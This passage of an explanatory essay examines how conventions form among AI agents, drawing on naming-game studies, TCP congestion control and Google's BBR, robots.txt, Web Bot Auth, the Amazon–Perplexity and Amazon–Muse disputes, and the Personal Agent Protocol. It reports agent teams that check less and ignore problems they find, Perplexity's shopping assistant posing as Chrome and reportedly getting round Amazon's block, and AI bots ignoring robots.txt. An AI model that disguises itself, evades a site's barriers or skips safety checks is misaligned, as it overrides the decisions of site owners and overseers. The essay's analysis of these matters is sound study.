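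The researchers also found that agents with no history sometimes showed no preference between two names, yet populations of the same agents settled on one name much more often than the other. The bias came from how the agents reacted to one another. In an invented example, a new agent is equally likely to choose Q or M. After a mismatch, an agent that chose Q switches to M 60% of the time, while an agent that chose M switches to Q only 40% of the time. Both agents now have a 60% chance of choosing M next, so M already leads, and each further mismatch favours it. A test of one new agent would miss this bias because it appears only after agents interact.

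A company could therefore test its agent thoroughly and still not know what rule a thousand copies would adopt. Lee and colleagues conclude from this line of research that aligning agents one at a time doesn't guarantee an aligned population. It hardly matters which letter agents settle on, but if the same kind of quirk led hotel agents to favour the longest stay, some travellers would lose their rooms for a reason that nobody had chosen or perhaps even noticed.

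In the last part of the study, the researchers added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the population abandoned its convention and adopted theirs. The share needed ranged from a few per cent of the population to more than half, depending on the model and on whether the population already tended to favour the new name. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found a tipping point of about 25% in a comparable experiment with people.

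This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes that no single party will set the conventions agents follow. One AI company could easily supply a quarter of the agents that contact hotels, whereas no single speaker controls a quarter of the people who use a language. If the company trained all its agents to insist on the earliest request, they would in effect be a committed minority, and the other agents might adopt the same convention. To outsiders the convention would seem to have emerged on its own, but it would be the largest supplier's policy, set without having to consult anyone else.

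Lee and colleagues also point out that the study involved two competing conventions among agents that were otherwise alike. Agents from rival firms will differ, and their biases may conflict. They may still converge, because an agent can copy a partner's choice without sharing its training. They could also form separate camps if they mostly deal with agents like themselves. Lee and colleagues describe a simulation by Piao and colleagues in which 10,000 agents polarised despite having cooperative goals.

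Norms that emerge can also be harmful. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) present a thought experiment in which agents in the welfare system end up scoring people implicitly. Something similar could happen with hotel bookings. Hotels' agents might each learn to be wary of travellers whom other hotels' agents had turned away. A person refused once by mistake would then find it harder to get a room anywhere, and would have no rule-maker to complain to because no one wrote the rule.

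### When agents share work or resources

Matching names is easy because each agent benefits immediately from success. Two studies from November 2026 looked at harder situations, and their results are less favourable to emergence.

Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why a team of agents can behave less safely than one agent working alone. They gave the agents software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem they found or pass it on. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably fix this. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

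Agents drift towards too much checking in the trust example, where each checks to protect itself, but they check too little in a team. There, one agent's check protects everyone but only that agent does the work, so each has a reason to hope that another will do it. The useful convention would have been for one particular agent to check. The agents could discuss this among themselves and were all working on the same task, but they did better when somebody assigned the role. Agents with competing principals would have even less reason to volunteer.

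In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. The hotel's limited capacity to answer requests is also a shared resource. A single agent for all travellers would have no reason to flood the hotel with copies of a request, because it would only delay itself.

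The study compares separate agents with complete centralisation, and rival firms are not going to hand their customers to one shared agent. It is evidence against the hope that agents which each serve their own user well will also produce a good result for the group. But it doesn't show that a company, a standards body or a government would write good rules. Separate agents under a published rule might do nearly as well as the single agent, or hardly better than they did with no rule.

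### Rules that cost something to keep

Naming games can still be relevant when a rule is a burden to follow. Suppose an agent scores 1 for matching and 0 for failing to match, and loses 0.3 in effort by using the established name. An agent that conforms still gets 0.7 and an agent that doesn't gets nothing, so the convention survives. A rule that agents must state whom they act for could work this way. The principal would lose some privacy, but if most hotels stopped answering agents that left the field blank, nearly all agents would fill it in.

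Giving way is a harder case because the two sides prefer different rules. Naming games support the claim that such a rule can last once everyone expects it. They are much weaker evidence about how it would start, since the agents in Ashery and colleagues' study had nothing at stake in which name won. Researchers could get better evidence by using models from several companies and rewarding half the agents more for one name and the other half more for another.

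We can learn almost nothing about flooding from naming games. An agent in a naming game loses points when it departs from the common practice, whereas an agent gains by flooding. Whatever makes agents converge on a letter would not make them patient, and they could just as well all learn to flood.

People sometimes develop burdensome rules without an authority imposing them. In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied disputes over stray cattle in Shasta County, California. Ranchers generally accepted responsibility for the damage their animals did, even in areas where the law didn't make them liable. Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of favours and grievances, and gossiped about anyone who didn't repay what they owed. In serious cases they might threaten to harm the stray animal. Ellickson thought that such norms develop in close-knit groups, where people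 will meet again and news spreads.

A hotel can refuse an agent that has behaved badly, and hotels could warn one another about it. This works only if the agent can't return under a new name, so these norms also depend on a rule about identification.

Bluffing could produce a stable convention that nobody would choose, even when hotels can't recognise the agents they deal with. If most agents understate their budgets, hotels' agents will learn to ignore claims about budgets. Lying then gains nothing, but a traveller who really can't pay more than €150 can't convince the hotel, and a room that would have suited both sides at that price may stay empty. As in Young's model, everyone ends up with the rule that is safe when others can't be trusted.

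## Do voluntary rules hold when breaking them pays?

The internet has been a test of this question since the late 1980s. A computer sending a file over a busy network gets more of the capacity if it keeps its speed up while others slow down, so the temptation is the same as with flooding the hotel's agent. Yet most computers do slow down, although no law requires it and the network has done little to penalise those that don't.

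### The collapse of 1986

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that a chain of machines passes along. A machine that receives packets faster than it can forward them holds them in a queue and discards new arrivals once the queue is full. Under TCP, the receiver confirms what has arrived, and a sender that waits too long for a confirmation sends the packet again.

In October 1986, this resending brought part of the network almost to a halt. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, reports that the speed between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. As queues grew, packets arrived late. Senders assumed they were lost and sent copies, which made the queues longer. The waiting time before resending that the TCP specification suggested worked only while the network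 was less than about 30% busy. Engineers use the term congestion collapse for a network that is full but carries many useless copies.

Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Mike Karels of the university rewrote the TCP software in Berkeley Unix, the university's operating system. They improved the estimate of how long to wait and added "slow start", which makes a new connection begin with a single packet and build up from there. Their third change was a rule of conduct under which a sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves the data it has in transit. As long as no packets are lost, it adds one packet per round trip. The rule took three lines of code, and Jacobson copied the pattern from a scheme by Raj Jain after hearing Jain present it at an IETF meeting.

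Jacobson tested the new software with four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Packets that were repeats | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
| Speed of each transfer, in kilobytes per second | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Capacity wasted, in kilobytes per second | 6 | None |

Without the rule, so much of the link's capacity was wasted that even the fastest transfer did no better than with it. But this compares a network where everyone follows the rule with one where nobody does, so it doesn't show what a single sender could gain by breaking the rule while the others kept it.

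### Two senders on one link

Suppose two senders share a link of capacity 10, starting at rates of 1 and 7. Each adds 1 per round, and both halve their rates when the total exceeds 10.

| Round | First sender | Second sender | Total | Rates after halving | Gap after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 8 | No halving | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.5 and 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 2.25 and 3.75 | 1.5 |
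| 8 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 12 | 2.625 and 3.375 | 0.75 |

The textbook chapter *Dynamics of TCP* explains why two senders on a link approach equal shares of it without exchanging messages or knowing how many others are using it. When both raise their sending rates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and when both halve their rates, the gap halves too. If they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would not shrink.

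Now suppose the first sender, which started at 1, never halves its rate. By round 4 it is ahead, at 5 against 3.25. By round 8 it is sending at 9 and has taken nearly the whole link, while the second sender has halved six times and is down to about 1.1. If the second sender stops halving as well, both rates climb without limit, the link discards everything above 10, and the resending starts again.

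### Why most senders complied

The internet's designers left congestion control to the computers at either end. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that they wanted to connect many kinds of network and couldn't assume that all of them could turn traffic away. Few senders ignored Jacobson's rule, although this design allowed them to.

People probably followed the halving rule mainly because it came as a default. Many companies based their networking software on Berkeley's, so a few teams of programmers decided how millions of computers would behave. Anyone who wanted to break the rule had to modify the core of an operating system. The rule also came with improvements that helped the sender directly. In one of Jacobson's tests, a single transfer ran at 7 kilobytes per second without slow start and 16 with it. Anyone who installed the new software for speed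 also got the halving rule.

Ordinary users also had little to gain from cheating. When someone downloads a film, the film company's server is the sender, so changing the viewer's laptop would mostly speed up uploads. Many transfers are also too short to run into congestion, as Duke and Fairhurst point out in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the IETF's current guidance. Operators of large servers had more to gain, but there were fewer of them, and their engineers met counterparts from other companies at the IETF and elsewhere, where a reputation for hogging the network would have been embarrassing. There is less direct evidence for the influence of reputation than for that of defaults, though Google's later conduct offers some.

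Self-interest may once have helped to hold senders back as well. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) studied what would happen if every sender adjusted its own rule to get as much speed as possible. They used mathematical analysis and simulation to look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no sender can do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. At that point, the network still worked reasonably efficiently with the older TCP software but very inefficiently with newer versions.

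Another paper from the same year, *Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002), suggests why. The older software stopped and restarted if it lost more than a few packets at once, so a greedy sender slowed itself down. The newer software could recover from many losses without restarting, which was an improvement for everyone but also removed most of the natural penalty for greedy sending.

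The newer software became common, and the internet didn't collapse again. Growing capacity may partly explain this. But if Akella and colleagues are right, senders had good reason to cheat and mostly didn't, which suggests that defaults mattered more than incentives.

Akella and colleagues also found a safeguard, based on a method called CHOKe, that needs few resources and no records of individual connections. When a packet reaches a congested machine, the machine compares it with a packet picked at random from the queue and discards both if they belong to the same connection. A connection that fills nine tenths of the queue will lose packets this way nine times in ten, while one that fills a tenth will lose them one time in ten.

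### Google changes its own rule

Jacobson's rule also had a technical weakness, because packets can be lost for reasons other than congestion, such as a poor wireless signal. CUBIC, a later algorithm that Linux uses by default, cuts its rate by 30% after a loss. According to *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), if 1% of packets are lost on a path with a 100-millisecond round trip, CUBIC can sustain at most 3 megabits per second, however fast the link is.

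In 2016 Google published an alternative called BBR, which Jacobson helped to design. It estimates how fast the path can deliver data and how long a round trip takes when the queues are empty, and sets its speed accordingly. The first version didn't slow down when it lost packets. Google made it the default for its own services, including YouTube, which then carried about 11% of US internet traffic.

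In early Google tests recounted in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019), one BBR connection took 40% of a link and one CUBIC connection took 60%, so BBR appeared to leave its competitors more than an equal share. The paper found that a single BBR connection still took about 40% when it competed with 16 CUBIC connections. An equal split would have given each of the 17 about 6%. The CUBIC connections averaged less than 4% each, and BBR got more than ten times as much as a typical one.

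They explain that BBR regularly sends 25% faster than its estimate to test whether more capacity is available. On a full link, this causes losses for everyone. The older connections back off, while BBR gets more data through and raises its estimate. It stops only when it reaches its cap on unconfirmed data in transit, which is twice the product of its estimated speed and estimated round-trip time.

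The size of that cap determines how the link is divided. Let *p* be the share that the older connections have between them, *c* the number of packets the link carries per second, and *q* the number the queue can hold. BBR's speed is then (1 − *p*)*c*. When it pauses to measure the round trip, the older connections' packets still occupy *pq* of the queue, so it measures a delay of about *pq*/*c*. The cap is therefore

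2 × (1 − *p*)*c* × *pq*/*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

BBR expands until its own packets in the queue, (1 − *p*)*q*, reach the cap. Setting the two equal gives *p* = 1/2, so BBR gets half the link. This result doesn't depend on the number of older connections, so BBR takes as much from 16 of them as from one. BBR also pauses to measure the round-trip time, which lowers its average share to about 40%.

Google had added the cap as a precaution against delayed confirmations, not to divide up capacity. When Ware and colleagues doubled the cap, BBR's share rose to about 75%, as the same equation predicts. A single setting in Google's software thus determined which traffic gave way, apparently without anyone at the company realising it.

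The 40% figure comes from laboratory tests of long transfers over links with large queues, at speeds typical of home connections, so it doesn't measure how much capacity YouTube takes from other traffic in everyday use. The tests do show that a sender can depart from the common rule for a legitimate reason and still leave much less capacity for senders that follow it.

### The repair, and the IETF's part in it

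Outside researchers began publishing criticism of BBR in 2017. At an IETF meeting in March 2019, Google's engineers listed the original version's faults, starting with low throughput for competing connections (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, *BBR v2*, 2019). This is the best evidence that reputation matters, since nobody could have compelled Google to admit the problem or work on it. The second version responded to packet losses, but according to Ware and colleagues, Google's early presentations of it didn't address the fixed 40% share.

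The third version of BBR aims to keep losses below 2% per round trip when it tests for more capacity, and to leave some room for other traffic, but it still doesn't share bandwidth steadily. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compared all three versions against CUBIC. The first consistently dominated CUBIC, and the second often gave way to it. The third alternated with it, one rising towards 7.5 megabits per second while the other fell to 2 or 3. Even a network where everyone used BBR might not be fair. *Revisiting TCP Congestion Control Throughput Models & Fairness Properties At Scale* (Philip, Ware and colleagues, 2021) found that competing BBR connections can get very unequal shares of bandwidth at the scale of the internet's core.

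The IETF responded slowly, and mostly with advice. Its 2025 guidance, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, requires the IETF community to consider how a proposed algorithm affects connections that use the existing standards, and recommends against deploying an experimental algorithm as a default. But Duke and Fairhurst concede that companies don't wait for the IETF's approval. CUBIC was already widely used and Linux's default before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023.

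An IETF working group adopted BBR as a project in October 2024, and the draft's editors, two from Google and one from Meta, were still posting new versions in July 2026. They intend to publish it as an experimental specification, although Google already describes its implementations as ready for production. Under its charter, reproduced in *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg) Internet Drafts*, the group doesn't assess whether anyone's software complies with the standards.

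The process has made coexistence with older algorithms an explicit goal, but it also favours large companies. *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (2026), a set of slides by the editors for the working group, says that a significant change to the algorithm should ideally have been through several large-scale deployments. A university can find a flaw with three servers and a switch, as Ware and colleagues did, but it needs a company like Google or Meta to test the fix in large-scale deployments.

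### What carries over to agents

The early history gives some reason to think that building a one-hour wait after a refusal into the leading firms' standard software could work. Developers could do as Jacobson did and package the rule with something their customers want, such as an update that stops agents from wasting money on hopeless requests.

But if a few developers supply most agents, one of them could also change the rule alone. BBR didn't change the packet format, so Google didn't need agreement from whoever ran the receiving computers. An agent's developer could likewise cut the wait from an hour to a minute without making any A2A message invalid. Bucknall and colleagues observe that internet and agent protocols both depend on soft power and network effects, because developers can deviate from a specification when they implement it.

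A developer could also do this by accident, as Google seems to have done, so it matters how people test agents. Testing one new agent against one existing agent could miss the problem, just as Google's comparison of two connections did. Researchers could instead simulate a hotel and have one company's agent compete with 16 from other companies. They wouldn't need access to anyone's code, although BBR's published code made it much easier to explain the results.

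The comparison fails when users care how their agent behaves. Hardly anyone tells a computer to stop halving its sending rate, because few people know that it does. But a traveller can easily tell an agent, without any programming, to keep asking until the courtyard room comes free. The developer could prevent users from overriding the waiting time, but a rival could then advertise an agent that never gives up.

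Agents also have more to gain by breaking the rules. An agent that waits an hour may lose the room for good, while a TCP sender that halves its rate loses a little speed for only a few rounds. The traveller will notice the lost room, but few people can tell why a web page took slightly longer to load. Defaults are therefore likely to be weaker for agents than they have been for TCP, especially when something scarce is at stake. They should work better for routine matters, such as how quickly to retry after a technical fault, where the principal has no reason to interfere.

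Jacobson himself didn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He thought the computers at either end of a connection could prevent overload, but only the machines where connections meet had enough information to share capacity fairly. He wanted those machines to discard most of the packets from any sender that took too much. Shenker later argued in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that what selfish users end up doing depends crucially on the rules built into such machines.

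A hotel is in a similar position, since it sees all the requests that reach it and can decide which to answer. It could limit the number of requests it answers from each agent, so that an agent would gain nothing by sending more. But a traveller's company could get round the limit by running ten agents, much as a program can get a larger share of a link by opening several connections that each obey Jacobson's congestion-control rule. The hotel would need to know which agents belong together, or be free to turn them all away.

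## Who decides whether an agent may enter a business's site

Businesses can turn agents away much more easily if the agents identify themselves and leave when told to. Website owners have wanted both from automated visitors since the early days of the web. Informal practice, a standards body, the courts and the companies themselves have each produced part of an answer.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

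In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that website owners publish a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that crawlers should avoid. A crawler is a program that visits web pages by following links, and search engines use crawlers to build their indexes. Owners can set rules for a specific crawler or for all of them, so a hotel can let one search engine's crawler visit every page and ask other crawlers to stay out of its booking pages. Search engines adopted the format although no authority required it.

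The IETF published robots.txt as a standard only in September 2022, in a text by Koster and three Google engineers. If a site has no such file, a crawler may visit everything, but if a server error stops it from fetching the file, it must treat the whole site as closed. Under the standard, the rules are requests rather than a form of access authorisation, so a site that needs to keep somebody out has to use a password or a block.

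Search engines had good reason to honour the request, because they wanted site owners to keep letting them in, and the owners wanted the visitors that search results brought. Google had more bargaining power, since a hotel that shut out its crawler would lose far more than Google would. An AI company that trains a model on a hotel's pages, or answers a traveller's question from them, may send few visitors back, so the hotel has more reason to refuse access and the company has less reason to care about the hotel's goodwill.

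Bots now comply with robots.txt inconsistently. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about bots, but the university study also found inconsistent compliance.

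Some of those requests come from programs whose makers don't think robots.txt applies to them. By late 2025, Google and Perplexity had stated that their programs generally ignore the file when fetching a page a user has asked for. OpenAI said the rules might not apply in that case, while Anthropic said its equivalent program would obey them. The companies that ignore the file can reasonably argue that a person who opens a hotel's page in a browser doesn't consult robots.txt first, so a program that opens the page for that person needn't either. But an agent comparing prices may open hundreds of pages and look at no advertisements, so to the hotel it looks much more like a crawler. Koster's convention doesn't settle whether such an agent should be treated like a browser or a crawler, because in 1994 hardly any program fell between the two.

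### What the IETF is adding

Two IETF working groups are trying to fill different gaps. One, AI Preferences, deals with what happens to content after a crawler has collected it, which robots.txt doesn't cover. Its drafts let a site state, in robots.txt or alongside each page, whether it objects to particular uses, such as training AI models. A hotel could then welcome search engines but object to training. The group missed its first target of August 2025, as participants disagreed about how to categorize the uses. Sites will still only be able to express a wish, and the group's work has little bearing on an agent that has come to book a room.

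The Web Bot Auth group deals with identity. At present, a program usually introduces itself with a "user-agent string", a line of text naming the browser or bot, which anyone can fake. Web Bot Auth replaces this with a cryptographic signature, in four steps:

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
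2. For each request, the agent's software lists what the signature covers, including the domain name of the site it is visiting and the times at which the signature starts and expires. It signs the list with the private key.
3. It sends the signature, the list and the address of the public key along with the request.
4. The hotel's server fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

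Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes this check. If a dishonest hotel copies the signature and uses it on another site, the check fails because the domain name doesn't match. The sender can also include a random number that is never repeated, so a site can spot a copied request.

The hotel can use a valid signature to identify which developer's key signed the request, but not who the traveller is. As with a signed A2A card, the signature doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Other agents can still send unsigned requests, though these will look more suspicious as more developers sign theirs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since July 2025. Whoever keeps the list of trusted keys also gains some influence. Many sites leave the list to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, so a new developer could sign every request correctly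 and still be blocked.

Whether a developer wants its agent to identify itself depends on how the site treats agents that do. Suppose that getting into a shop is worth 10 to an agent. If the agent disguises itself as an ordinary browser, the shop catches it half the time, and it loses 4 if caught, perhaps because the shop suspends its user's account. Disguise is then worth an average of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 4) = 3. Identifying itself is better for the agent only if the shop admits more than 30% of the agents that do so. If the shop refuses all of them, the agent gains nothing by identifying itself, and the shop would have to catch more than 71% of disguised visits to make staying away the better choice. A rule that agents must identify themselves is therefore hard to sustain if shops use it only to exclude them, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows.

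### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's lawyer described the dispute between the two companies in a letter to Perplexity's chief executive (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a version that got round the barrier within 24 hours.

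Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the case depended on whose permission counted and who was accessing the computer.

Amazon argued that a customer's permission wasn't enough, because the store belonged to Amazon. Kaba relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which kept using the site after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. He also argued that transparency let Amazon restrict agents that put customers' data at risk or gave them worse service, for example by missing the chance to add an item to an existing delivery.

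Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's servers made no direct requests to Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity also maintained that Amazon's real aim was to suppress a competitor that threatened its income from advertising and upselling.

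On 9 March 2026 district court judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. Users' permission made no difference to her conclusion. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. The order would have let Amazon, and potentially any other site, exclude an agent by sending a letter, but a few days later the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

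On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court held that the assistant is a tool. The requests that reached Amazon came from the user's browser, so the user had accessed the store. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI-assisted browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged it to reject that reading (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

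The judges stressed that their decision was narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result might change if the developer had more control over the agent, or if its servers contacted the site directly. These are odd distinctions on which to base a convention, because a hotel bears the same cost and risk whether a request comes from the traveller's laptop or from a data centre. A developer may also be able to escape liability by redesigning its product without changing how its agent behaves.

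The ruling helped Perplexity a good deal because, at least for now, Amazon can no longer threaten it with a hacking claim. It may have helped users less. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. In a comment on McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue those customers instead. He sees no easy answer. If the law enforces every site's wishes, people may break rules they have never read. But Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and sites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors.

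Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches the store, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling rested on that point.

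The contract claim is also difficult because, according to PPC Land, Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity isn't a party to its Conditions of Use. Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail, as one did against the data company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit accepted hiQ's argument that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ. Unlike hiQ, which was bound by LinkedIn's agreement, Perplexity says it has no agreement with Amazon. It is unclear whether the district court has ruled on the amended complaint. As of December 2026, the August decision appears to stand, no injunction keeps Comet out, and whether Perplexity must respect Amazon's refusal remains open.

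### Amazon shuts out Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent without waiting for the courts. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can buy things for its users, in early September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who had sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to.

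Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, that Meta had given no warning that Muse would visit the store, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. Constantin also quotes Amazon's general position that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon thus wants agents' developers to accept both rules, that agents identify themselves and that they leave when told to.

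Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement. California has required delivery apps to have such agreements since 2021, which gives the comparison some legal support. The California law also shows that a legislature could settle the question for shopping agents, which the Ninth Circuit declined to do. But Amazon hasn't always asked for agreement itself. Its "Buy for Me" feature purchases goods from other retailers' sites, and CNBC reported in January 2026 that several small retailers had found their products listed on Amazon without their consent. Amazon told them they could opt out, so it was treating retailers that hadn't objected as if they had agreed.

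Commercial interest helps explain both positions. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. Amazon objects that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages. Those parts may help customers, but Amazon also can't show advertisements to shoppers who never see its pages. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

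Without a court order, the block gave Amazon back much of the power it had lost in August. Few other businesses could do the same. Amazon could recognise Muse even though, according to Amazon, Muse didn't identify itself. Amazon is also so big that an assistant is noticeably less useful if it can't shop there. An independent hotel has neither advantage, and if it turns away a popular agent, the traveller will probably book somewhere else. Exclusion by a company as large as Amazon may also raise questions under competition law.

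### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October, 16 days after the block began, Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. Sierra sells companies AI agents that talk to their customers. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists the other partners as Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Draft 0.1 of the protocol followed on 9 October.

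Poppy's designers think that businesses and agents are wasting effort on detection and disguise because either a company blocks an agent completely, or the agent signs in as its user and can do whatever the user can. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* illustrates the options in between with a hotel, where any agent might search for rooms, one whose user has signed in might see existing reservations, and one with the user's approval might book. In terms of the earlier calculation, Poppy tries to raise an honest agent's chance of admission so that disguise is no longer worth the trouble.

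If the hotel in the running example adopted Poppy, it would first publish a file called poppy.json at a standard address on its website. The file lists the hotel's name and domain, the server that handles sign-in, the kinds of permission available, and the address of the hotel's own agent if it has one. The traveller's agent reads the file and then checks with the sign-in server that it serves the hotel's domain. Without this check, a fraudulent site could falsely claim a connection to a sign-in service.

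The agent can start as a guest, which is enough to ask whether the courtyard room is free on Friday or what the cancellation policy is. If it needs the traveller's account, the traveller signs in on the hotel's own page using OAuth, so the agent never has to see the password. A hotel can also let the agent sign in with the traveller's email address and password, which is more convenient but exposes the password to the agent.

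The traveller then decides whether the agent may only view the account ("read") or also make changes ("write"). This permission lasts until the traveller or the hotel revokes it. The hotel decides whether the agent works through ordinary web pages, a programming interface (which can use MCP), or a conversation with the hotel's agent. One session covers all three, so the hotel can tell that the agent that asked about cancellations at noon is the same one that booked at one o'clock.

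The protocol includes one clear rule of conduct, which requires each side in a conversation to say whether a person or an AI is speaking. This applies even when both sides are AIs, a case the EU's disclosure duty mostly doesn't cover.

The arrangement benefits both sides but gives the business more control. The business decides which personal agents to admit, how their users sign in and what they can do afterwards. The traveller can narrow the agent's permission but can't make the hotel accept the agent. The arrangement is close to what Amazon has demanded since 2025, yet Meta helped to write it within weeks of refusing to take Amazon out of Muse. Meta may have decided that a recognised agent with limited access to many shops is worth more than a disguised one, or it may want a published standard to cite against companies that refuse its agent altogether.

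### What Poppy leaves out

*Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from poppy.md, an independent site that tracks the project, lists payments, push notifications and finer permissions as still to come. The lack of finer permissions matters most for conduct. The only permissions are "read" and "write", so a traveller can't use them to let an agent book a room but not cancel one, or to cap its spending at €200.

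The Personal Agent Protocol home page doesn't address liability either. Suppose an agent with "write" permission books a non-refundable room for the wrong Friday. The session record would show that the agent made the booking and that the traveller had authorised it to make changes. Contracts and the courts would still have to determine whether the traveller, the agent's developer or the hotel should bear the loss.

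The home page also doesn't address conflicts of interest. An agent's developer might take commission from one hotel chain and steer travellers towards it, and a sign-in procedure would not reveal this. The question arises for Poppy's founders because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Sierra stands to sell more agents if more businesses choose to deal with personal agents through conversation.

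Poppy's largest gap is that it covers only companies that take part. If a shop publishes no poppy.json, an agent can still visit its web pages in disguise, and the shop can still try to catch it. According to poppy.md, 35 more "design partners" joined on 9 October, including OpenAI, Cloudflare, Mastercard and Visa. As of 11 October, the announcements didn't name Amazon, Anthropic or Google. Amazon's absence means the protocol hasn't settled the dispute that made it seem urgent. The partner list, like A2A's list of supporters, is weak evidence that companies use the protocol.

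### A crowd of commerce protocols

Several other groups have published protocols that cover part of the same transaction.

| Protocol | Main backers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) | Sierra and Meta | Signing in to a business, and what the agent may do there |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify and retailers | Finding products, checkout and after-sales service |
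| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout inside an assistant, with payment tokens |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | Proving an agent's identity on each request |

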